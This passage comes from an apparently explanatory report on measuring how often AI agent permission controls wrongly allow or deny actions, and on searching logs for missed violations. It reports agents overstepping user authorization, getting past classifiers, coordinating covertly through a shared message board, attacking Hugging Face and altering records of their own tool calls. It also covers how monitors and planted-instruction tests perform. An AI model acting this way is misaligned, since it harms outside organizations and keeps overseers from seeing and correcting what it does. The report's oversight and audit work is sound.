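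The same review doesn't measure the false-allow rate. The 900 correct denials are the unauthorized attempts that the gateway stopped, but the reviewers don't know how many it let through. The rate is 0% if it let none through and 50% if it let through 900. Reading the denials more carefully won't reveal the rate, because any false allows are among the 39,000 allowed calls that nobody has read.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI control that reviews actions its coding agent wants to take outside a sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The reviewer therefore approved about 99% of the actions it reviewed, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Neither figure is an error rate, because the snapshot doesn't show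 how many of the seven denials were mistakes.

### Counting by action or by session

Suppose the support agent requests an unauthorized refund ten times in one chat, changing the wording each time, and the gateway denies nine requests but allows the tenth, so the refund is paid. The false-allow rate is 10% per action but 100% per chat, because the gateway failed in the only chat that tested it.

Repeated requests can also inflate the count of false denies. If the gateway wrongly blocks a refund and the agent retries it five times, the log records six false denies, although only one customer was affected.

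A small error rate per action matters more in long sessions. With a false-deny rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, a session of 100 authorized actions has a 33% chance of at least one false deny. Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, so the true share of affected sessions is probably lower. The retailer should report the number of false denies and the number of sessions affected, along with how many actions a typical chat contains.

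### Sampling the allowed calls

To look for false allows, the retailer draws 2,000 of the 39,000 allowed calls at random. Suppose reviewers find no unauthorized action among them. The formula that gave the number of tempting tasks, solved for p instead, gives the 95% upper bound on the share of unauthorized actions:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.15%

If the reviewers find no unauthorized actions in the sample, the upper bound for all 39,000 allowed calls is about 58 unauthorized actions. The true number may well be zero, but if it were above 58, more than 95% of samples this size would include at least one. For a clean sample of n calls, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many calls. If the reviewers find one unauthorized action instead of none, the bound rises to about 0.24%, or 92 of the 39,000 calls.

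The false-allow rate depends on the number of correct denials as well as the number of false allows. With the retailer's 900 correct denials and at most 58 false allows, the rate is at most 58/958, or about 6%. In a quieter month with 20 correct denials, the same clean sample would be consistent with a rate as high as 58/78, or about 74%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every violation. The retailer can check this by planting known violations among the sampled calls. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, the 2,000 calls count as about 1,600, and the bound rises from 58 to 73. No sample can include actions that are missing from the record.

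### Sampling by risk

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on harmless calls. Suppose the allowed calls are 30,100 order lookups, 6,000 emails and 2,900 refunds. The retailer could instead review every refund over $100 and a larger share of the emails and smaller refunds. This table gives the 95% upper bound on the number of unauthorized calls in each group if reviewers find none.

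| Allowed calls | Total | Random sample | Upper bound | Sample by risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $100 | 200 | 10 | 52 | 200 | 0 |
| Refunds up to $100 | 2,700 | 138 | 58 | 800 | 10 |
| Emails | 6,000 | 308 | 58 | 700 | 26 |
| Order lookups | 30,100 | 1,544 | 58 | 300 | 299 |

Both samples contain 2,000 calls. Sampling by risk gives much tighter bounds for refunds and emails but a looser one for lookups. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, so the chance that at least one of several is too low is higher than 5%.

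The retailer must then weight the results. Suppose the sample by risk contains 2 unauthorized small refunds and 3 unauthorized lookups. The unweighted rate is 5 in 2,000, or 0.25%, but each sampled lookup represents about 100 lookups, while each sampled small refund represents about 3.4. The weighted estimate is 7 unauthorized small refunds and 301 unauthorized lookups, or 0.79% of all allowed calls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* weighted its sample in the same way. Its reviewers labeled 60 rules from each of three groups, and each labeled rule represented 63 rules in the largest group and 2.4 in the smallest.

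Within each group, the retailer still has to choose calls at random. Reviewers who pick suspicious-looking calls may find more violations, but they can't use that count to estimate the violation rate. The groups should also depend on facts such as the tool and the amount, not on the control's risk score. Otherwise, a dangerous call that the control wrongly scores as safe would go into the group that reviewers check least.

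### The three datasets for Claude Code's auto mode

Random samples contain so few violations that developers often collect known violations separately to measure false allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a test of the auto mode classifier, a language model that approves or blocks tool calls and replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Read-only tools, edits to files inside the project, and calls that match the user's own narrow permission rules run without the classifier. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which decides in up to two stages. Stage 1 gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err toward blocking. If it flags a call, stage 2 reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

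The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. It makes sense to withhold the explanations from the retailer's human reviewers too.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets:

| | 10,000 real tool calls: false denies | 52 real overeager actions: false allows | 1,000 synthetic data leaks: false allows |
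|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 removed about 810 of the 850 false denies. It also let through 39 more of the synthetic leaks and roughly five more of the real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 actions. A standard 95% interval for the classifier's true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for stage 1 doesn't match any whole number of actions, since 3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 is 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

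The interval covers only chance variation, and how Anthropic chose the 52 actions may matter more. They come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is therefore missing actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used this set while developing the classifier, to tune stage 1 and decide which parts of the conversation to include. A classifier usually does somewhat better on cases its developers have worked with than on new ones.

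The 0.4% false-deny rate is based on about 40 blocked calls out of 10,000 from Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it assumed they were because they came from ordinary work, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Reasonable human labelers could also disagree about whether such a request gives permission.

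The 17% is also a rate per action. After a denial, the agent may try another way, and auto mode stops the agent only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Similar requests tend to get similar answers, so the real figure for similar attempts is probably lower, but nobody has published it.

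### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic, using 128 prompts they wrote for four kinds of routine work: canceling jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting code branches. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left something vague, such as which of several similar jobs to cancel. The researchers decided in advance which items each prompt authorized the agent to change.

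The agent took 253 actions that changed something. This table separates them by route, with the counts worked out from the published rates and totals:

| | Unauthorized, allowed | Unauthorized, denied | Authorized, allowed | Authorized, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Skipped the classifier (93) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions (253) | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

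The false-allow rate is 115/142, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The 93 actions that skipped the classifier, 36.8% of the total, were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Excluding them lowers the false-allow rate only to 64/91, or 70.3%, so the classifier also missed most of the unauthorized actions it evaluated.

Leaving them out raises the false-deny rate from 22/111 (19.8%) to 22/69 (31.9%). Some of those 22 denials are repeats of the same command, because the agent often retried a blocked restart.

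The edits happened because Ji and colleagues used simulated command-line tools and stored the state of jobs and files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited the stored state directly. This was most common in the file-deletion tasks, where the false-allow rate reached 92.9%. On many real systems, editing a local file would not cancel a job on a remote server. But some teams manage their infrastructure through files in a project, and they do face this gap.

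Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labeled the actions by comparing them with the fixed lists. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, for a kappa of 0.82. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the false-allow rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. That understates the uncertainty, because a similar rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. However, changing 30 labels could not bring the false-allow rate close to 17%.

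### Why 17% and 81% measure different things

Ji and colleagues write that Anthropic measured its 17% on production traffic. In fact, Anthropic measured it on the 52 selected actions and used ordinary traffic only for false denies. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) then sets the two figures side by side, as if further testing had found the same error rate to be much higher. The tests differ in almost every respect:

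| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the actions | Employees' real sessions | 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts |
| Which actions counted | Those that someone denied or flagged | Every action that changed something |
| What made an action unauthorized | A judgment about a real session | A fixed list of items for each prompt |
| False allows | About 9 of 52 | 115 of 142 |
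| 95% interval | 9% to 30% | 74% to 87% |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain the difference. The choice of cases could explain much of it. A command that force-pushes over shared code looks dangerous, but a command that cancels the wrong one of two similar jobs looks the same as one that cancels the right one. To catch that mistake, the classifier would need information about whose job it was. It often lacks this because Anthropic withholds tool results to protect it from planted instructions. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier was better at stopping bulk deletions than a targeted deletion of one wrong item, although they caution that part of this pattern comes from the mix of tasks.

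Serdar and Mertayak's false-deny rate is hard to compare with Anthropic's 0.4% because, as they point out, holding an action may be the sensible response when the instructions are truly ambiguous.

An operator can't take either figure as the false-allow rate for its own work. Situations like those in the stress test will be rare for a team whose agents mostly edit code under precise instructions, but common for a team that tells an agent to "clean up the old jobs" on a shared cluster. Both figures also describe the classifier as it was in early 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since. For example, the version it described in August checks whether a code repository is public before allowing the agent to send code there.

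### The comparison with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with the people it replaces. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The four combinations follow from the published totals:

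| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, and both were tested on the same commands, so neither had easier cases. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits with people no longer reading them. The people labeling the retailer's calls could also stop reading and mislabel some, which is another reason to plant known violations among the calls.

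The result applies less clearly to developers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. However, real users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most prompts are probably for safe commands. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done on the harder cases among the 52 overeager actions and the ambiguous prompts. It also didn't measure how often either side blocks a safe command.

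Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (a severity of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

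These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference between the modes could come from the flagging. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the risk is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't check for this or calculate a confidence interval.

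Users also chose their own mode. Developers who work on production databases may prefer to approve each action themselves, and their mistakes would do more damage whichever mode they used. Assigning users to a mode at random would solve this problem, as it does in the retailer's staged rollout.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often people agreed with the model that assigned the severity grades. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can favor outputs like their own, and lists this as a weakness of its labels because Claude models assigned them to other Claude models' work. If the grader in Anthropic's study was also a Claude model, it may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

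Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. It also chose the tests, and it reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review in all of them. The evidence is still worth considering, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17%. The tester experiment is stronger evidence than the flagged sessions because it has full counts and a fair comparison. Auto mode's error rate now affects most users of the product, since auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

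### Tests by outside organizations

Anthropic also commissioned tests from two other companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never received. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures also include the attacks Anthropic had worked on.

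Trajectory Labs tested 72 attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.42% for each model. But ten runs of the same attack have much in common, and counting each attack once gives 0 successes in 72 and an upper bound of 4.1%.

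The result is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works. With permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, would like more independent confirmation of these results.

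In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a later measurement from outside the company that includes auto mode. They present the control with calls that a task doesn't need, rather than waiting for an agent to attempt one. They built these calls from the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, whose reference solutions show which calls each task requires. Each call's label follows from how it was built, so nobody has to judge the calls afterwards.

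Their main score, over-privilege leakage, weights each call by the harm it could do:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls)

An unneeded read that harms nobody has a weight of 1, and an unneeded, irreversible payment to a stranger has a weight of 27. Suppose a test contains 40 such reads and 10 such payments. A control that allows all the reads and denies all the payments allows 80% of the unneeded calls, but its leakage is 40/310, or 13%, because leakage counts each call by its weight. A second score is the share of needed calls that the control allows.

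Leakage isn't the same as a false-allow rate, because an unneeded call isn't always an unauthorized one. In one AgentDojo task, the agent updates a rent payment, and Ajar counts checking the account balance as an unneeded call, though most banks wouldn't consider it unauthorized. But the method does test the control on calls that the agent might never have made by itself. Sharma and colleagues compared five controls and found two that differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Scores also changed when they asked the same questions again. An operator whose control uses a language model should therefore send each test request several times, because one correct denial doesn't show that the control will deny the same request next time.

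None of these error rates shows how many unauthorized actions get through in practice, since that also depends on how often the agent attempts them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured attempts with the permission checks turned off. The agents were given ordinary tasks with a tempting way to overstep, such as a cleanup job in a folder that also held the only backup of some passwords. Fixed rules, not a model, decided whether a run had gone too far. A person then relabeled 50 of the runs. The rules had flagged every run that the person considered a violation, but 24% of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of task.

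In 76 paired tasks, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated what the user consented to, and in 15.8% when the researchers removed that statement. On a larger set of 500 tasks, the figure was 27.7%. Multiplying any of these figures by 17% or 81% would not give a valid estimate of the danger of auto mode, because the tasks, definitions and units all differ. The retailer can avoid this problem by measuring both quantities on its own agent, with the same policy and the same reviewers.

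## Searching stored logs for unauthorized actions nobody noticed

A random sample can estimate how many unauthorized actions got past the control, but it is a poor way to find them. If ten of the retailer's 39,000 allowed calls were unauthorized, a sample of 2,000 would have a 41% chance of containing any of them. To find the rest, the retailer has to search its stored log for signs of a violation. This look-back review can cover months of records, and the retailer can repeat it whenever it learns of a new sign to look for.

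### What to search for

The simplest search is to run the structural rules over the whole archive again. This is useful even if a program checked each entry when it arrived, because some evidence only turns up later. Suppose the retailer discovers in June that its gateway has ignored the order number on approvals since March. It can then search three months of refunds for any whose approval was for a different order.

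Other violations appear only when the tester combines several entries. One sign is a denied action that later succeeds by another route, which the refund query below looks for. Another is a credential used outside its task. The retailer's payment key should appear only in calls from the gateway, so a call from any other machine needs an explanation. So does a refund issued at 3 a.m. when no chat was open. The retailer can also plant a decoy key that no task requires and search for any attempt to use it.

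Agents can also divide an action among themselves. If six sub-agents each refund $50 to the same card, every refund is within the $100 limit. A tester can find the $300 total by grouping the log by card, but would probably miss it when grouping by agent. The tester may also want to list the files and folders that agents on unrelated tasks both write to and read from, because agents can use them to pass messages.

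In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was meant to work alone. Three investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

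OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the location of the message board instead and found 1,196. The retailer should search for shared places as well as known attack steps, because an agent that only passes messages may never take one of those steps.

### A query for the refund agent

This query looks for customers who received money by another route after the gateway denied a refund in March:

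1. List every refund the gateway denied in March, with the customer, order, amount and time.
2. For each denial, collect all refunds, store credit and payment ledger entries for the same customer over the next seven days.
3. Remove any payment with an earlier approval for the same order and amount.
4. Add up the remaining payments. Keep the case if they total more than $100, or if any ledger entry lacks a call identifier from the gateway.
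5. Give reviewers the denial, the later payments and the chats, starting with the largest total.

| Order | Denied request | Payments in the next seven days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5512 | $180 | Two $90 refunds without approval | Review |
| 6120 | $150 | $150 refund with prior approval | Remove |
| 7045 | $130 | $40 refund for another item | Remove |
| 8201 | $250 | $250 in the ledger with no gateway identifier | Review |

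The query searches by customer because the agent may succeed in a later chat. It must also cover records up to April 7, or it will miss payments that followed the last denials in March.

A match doesn't prove a violation, since the customer with two $90 refunds may have returned two items, and an employee may have issued the $250 refund by hand. The query also misses money sent to a different customer's card and anything that happened after seven days. A longer window would catch more of these delayed payments but also return more legitimate ones. Before relying on the query, the retailer should insert a few invented cases into a copy of the log and check that the query returns them.

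### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Queries find only patterns someone thought to write down. A language model can read a whole session and flag behavior that no query describes, but people have to check what it flags. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published the results of one such review.

Snowflake's detector puts a session's messages, tool calls and results in order, and splits long sessions into overlapping parts. A structured triage step selects parts for a separate adjudication stage, and the detector then combines the findings into one result per session. Each finding keeps the identifiers of the original events so that a reviewer can look them up. If a model fails or returns a malformed answer, the system records a failure so that an unchecked session isn't mistaken for a harmless one.

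Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from Snowflake's internal data, comparing the original request with the agent's actions, the evidence of authorization and the outcome.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that turn out to be real detections:

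precision = 21 / 610 ≈ 3.4%

If both candidates and all 26 unresolved sessions were real, precision would rise to 49/610, or 8.0%. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the model's confidence did little to make up for missing context.

The 21 confirmed sessions can't be counted as 21 false allows, because some contained only attempts that a control had blocked, and some involved a person directing the agent to do something forbidden. The detector looks mainly for cyber misuse by users, and Snowflake says it isn't designed to find every kind of agent misbehavior.

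The review also gives no rate of missed cases, because Snowflake's reviewers read only sessions that the detector had flagged. If m is the number of real cases among the unflagged sessions, the share that the detector caught is:

recall = 21 / (21 + m)

If the search missed no real cases, its recall is 100%. If it missed 189, its recall is 10%. Precision is 3.4% in both cases. To estimate the number missed, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. If there were 50,000 unflagged sessions and a sample of 2,000 contained no real cases, the 95% upper bound on the number missed would be about 75, so recall could still be as low as 22%. Snowflake declines to present its findings as accuracy in production.

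The paper reports 98.2% accuracy for faster models planned for use, but accuracy is a weak measure when violations are rare. If one session in 100 contained a violation, a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

### How reliable the screening models are

Wijk and colleagues had to screen about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the work to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they didn't notice some of the agents' mistakes for some time and expect that others remain.

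In one investigation, some agents had altered the record of their own tool calls. Screening models found 96 transcripts with such changes, about 7% of the total, but missed several that the investigators already knew about, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators could detect these misses only because they had known cases to compare with the results, so the retailer should keep a set of confirmed violations and run every new screening model on it.

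Screening logs in several rounds leaves less for people to review, but each round can miss real violations. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI's wider log review starts with a broad search, followed by three AI passes and then human investigators. If each AI pass kept 90% of the real violations it received and the passes' errors were independent, 73% of those found by the search would reach a person. The retailer can estimate this loss by having its reviewers check a random sample of the sessions each pass rejects.

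### What the records of the Hugging Face attack established

The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. The record of these actions didn't show who had sent the intruder.

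OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect the events in their systems because both had kept records with details in common. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about activity in OpenAI's systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

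Wijk and colleagues then checked how complete the agents' transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing partly because containers had reset. The retailer could do the same check by tracing 100 random ledger entries back to the gateway's log.

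The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were enough to describe the course of the attack, but estimates like these might not show whether a supervisor approved a refund ten seconds before or after payment. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it. Tamper-evident entries would have helped show whether the board had been edited.

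A search can also find only actions within the period and systems it covers. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Casar complained that the company had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorized internet access from training and evaluation. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. If those reports are accurate, searching the monitoring logs cannot show what the models did while those systems were disconnected.

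### How long discovery took

Detection delay is the time from an unauthorized action until the operator discovers it. The people affected may learn of it later, because the operator still has to investigate and tell them.

| Incident in 2026 | Date of the action | OpenAI's discovery | Notice to the affected organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | June 18 | Mid-August, about 58 days later | September 10, 84 days after the action |
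| Bushfire data, New South Wales | June, day not published | September 29, 91 to 120 days later | After a 48-hour review |
| Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20, nine days after the first breach of production | July 20, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |

In the Medicare case, an agent opened non-public files while researching government spending. Zahn reports that in mid-August OpenAI's review found this case and activity on three other Australian sites. The bushfire case came to light six weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, attributes the gap to the volume of data OpenAI has to search.

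Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An operator should therefore search its own logs when another company announces an unexplained intrusion. It can start by searching for the addresses, account names and times in the announcement.

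OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led responders to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led responders to a compromised internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

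People had seen the evidence and underestimated it, so more recording would not have solved this problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A look-back review should therefore include alerts that staff closed as harmless. Three alerts about the same shared service may justify an investigation even if each one seemed minor.

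OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but the company expanded that monitoring after studying the attack, so detecting it is an easy test.

Outsiders may notice an agent's unauthorized actions before the operator does, because the targeted system keeps its own record. Fortune describes how researchers used the pages of DseWiki, a German wiki, to trace the activity of OpenAI's agents. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' posts in June. The activity stopped soon after the site received visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and stopped the agents, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The retailer should give outsiders an easy way to report strange behavior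 by its agent and should send those reports to the people who search the logs.

### The wider review and who was told

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its training and evaluation records month by month for other cases. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organizations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems. It leans towards sending one in unclear cases, so the total may include organizations whose systems were not broken into. OpenAI says a notice does not mean that anyone's private information was accessed.

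The cases include agents that got around access controls, used exposed credentials or posted unwanted material on other people's websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case the company has found. The totals will probably rise. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the review was still under way at the start of October and that OpenAI expected it to take months.

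The retailer should decide in advance whom it will tell and how quickly. In the Medicare case, about 26 of the 84 days of delay came after OpenAI had found the activity, so faster searching would not have shortened that part.

### How long to keep the log

An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would delete an entry from June 18 on July 18, about four weeks before OpenAI found the Medicare case and 54 days before the Australian government heard about it. A search after July 18 could not find that entry.

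A 90-day log would still contain the entry on September 10, with six days to spare. It would be too short for the bushfire case, which took at least 91 days to find. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack also begins on April 20, when agents first wrote a file to the shared software store, 91 days before the company linked its agents to the attack.

The retailer can set a minimum from three periods:

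retention ≥ longest expected delay + time to investigate + earlier history needed

The company would keep the log for 180 days to cover a delay of 120 days, 30 days to investigate, and the 30 days of earlier refunds needed for the running totals. It can shorten this period by copying the relevant entries to separate storage as soon as someone suspects a violation, which protects them from routine deletion.

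Even 180 days may be too short, because the published detection delays come from cases in which the records survived. Cases in which an operator deleted its log before anyone looked are missing from those figures, so the longest real delay may be longer than the longest published one.

The retailer must also keep whatever it needs to interpret the log, including old policy versions, the dated list of supervisors, the approval records and any decryption keys. If it keeps refund records for six months but approval records for only one, it can no longer classify most of the older refunds over $100 as authorized or unauthorized. The payment provider may delete its ledger on a different schedule, so the retailer may need to export a copy.

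### What storage and review cost

Storage is cheap for a small deployment. The retailer produces 82 megabytes of records a month, or about half a gigabyte over six months. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing six months of records would cost about one cent a month, though storing full chats as well would add to the cost.

Reviewing logs costs far more than storing them. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data, which would cost roughly $1 million a month to store at the same assumed price. The search uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million over 30 days. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

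Human review adds to the expense. If Snowflake's reviewers had spent ten minutes on each of the 610 flagged sessions, the review would have taken about 102 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case. An operator can spend less by running cheap queries on structured fields first, then using models to screen sessions that involve money, credentials or denied requests. It should also screen a random sample of the remaining sessions to find out what its queries miss.

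Saving money is a poor reason to delete a small log early. If the retailer can't review everything now, it can keep the records and search them when it has a specific suspicion.

### Privacy limits and the EU AI Act

Privacy is a better reason to delete some of the log. The retailer's chats contain names, addresses and complaints, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a specific purpose, which does not include possible future use. The retailer should write down which violations it searches for, which fields those searches need and how long it may take to discover a violation.

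The retailer can then set different retention periods for different fields. It might keep tool names, amounts, decisions and hashed order numbers for 180 days and chat text for 30, unless a chat becomes part of an investigation. The refund query would still work on records more than 30 days old, but without the chat text, reviewers could no longer judge what the customer had asked for. As with redaction, the retailer should test which verdicts reviewers could no longer reach.

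The search also exposes people's data to reviewers and models. Snowflake replaces identities with aliases and redacts sensitive data before a session reaches the model. Authorized reviewers can look up the real identity separately. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the session doesn't go to the model. Those sessions need another form of review, or violations in them could go unnoticed.

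Logs can also reveal a privacy breach nobody had noticed. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites. An investigator needs some record of what an agent sent to find and remove it, but a log that stores every argument in full contains a second copy of the data.

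Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organization that uses the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

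These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

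Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the delays in the Medicare and bushfire cases. But for most systems, Article 12 says what the log is for but doesn't list the fields it must contain, so a company could keep a log for the required period and still be unable to tell whether anyone approved a refund. The retailer's support agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the retailer would have to choose its own retention period. If the retailer also used an agent to screen job applicants, the six-month minimum would apply to that agent's logs from December 2027.
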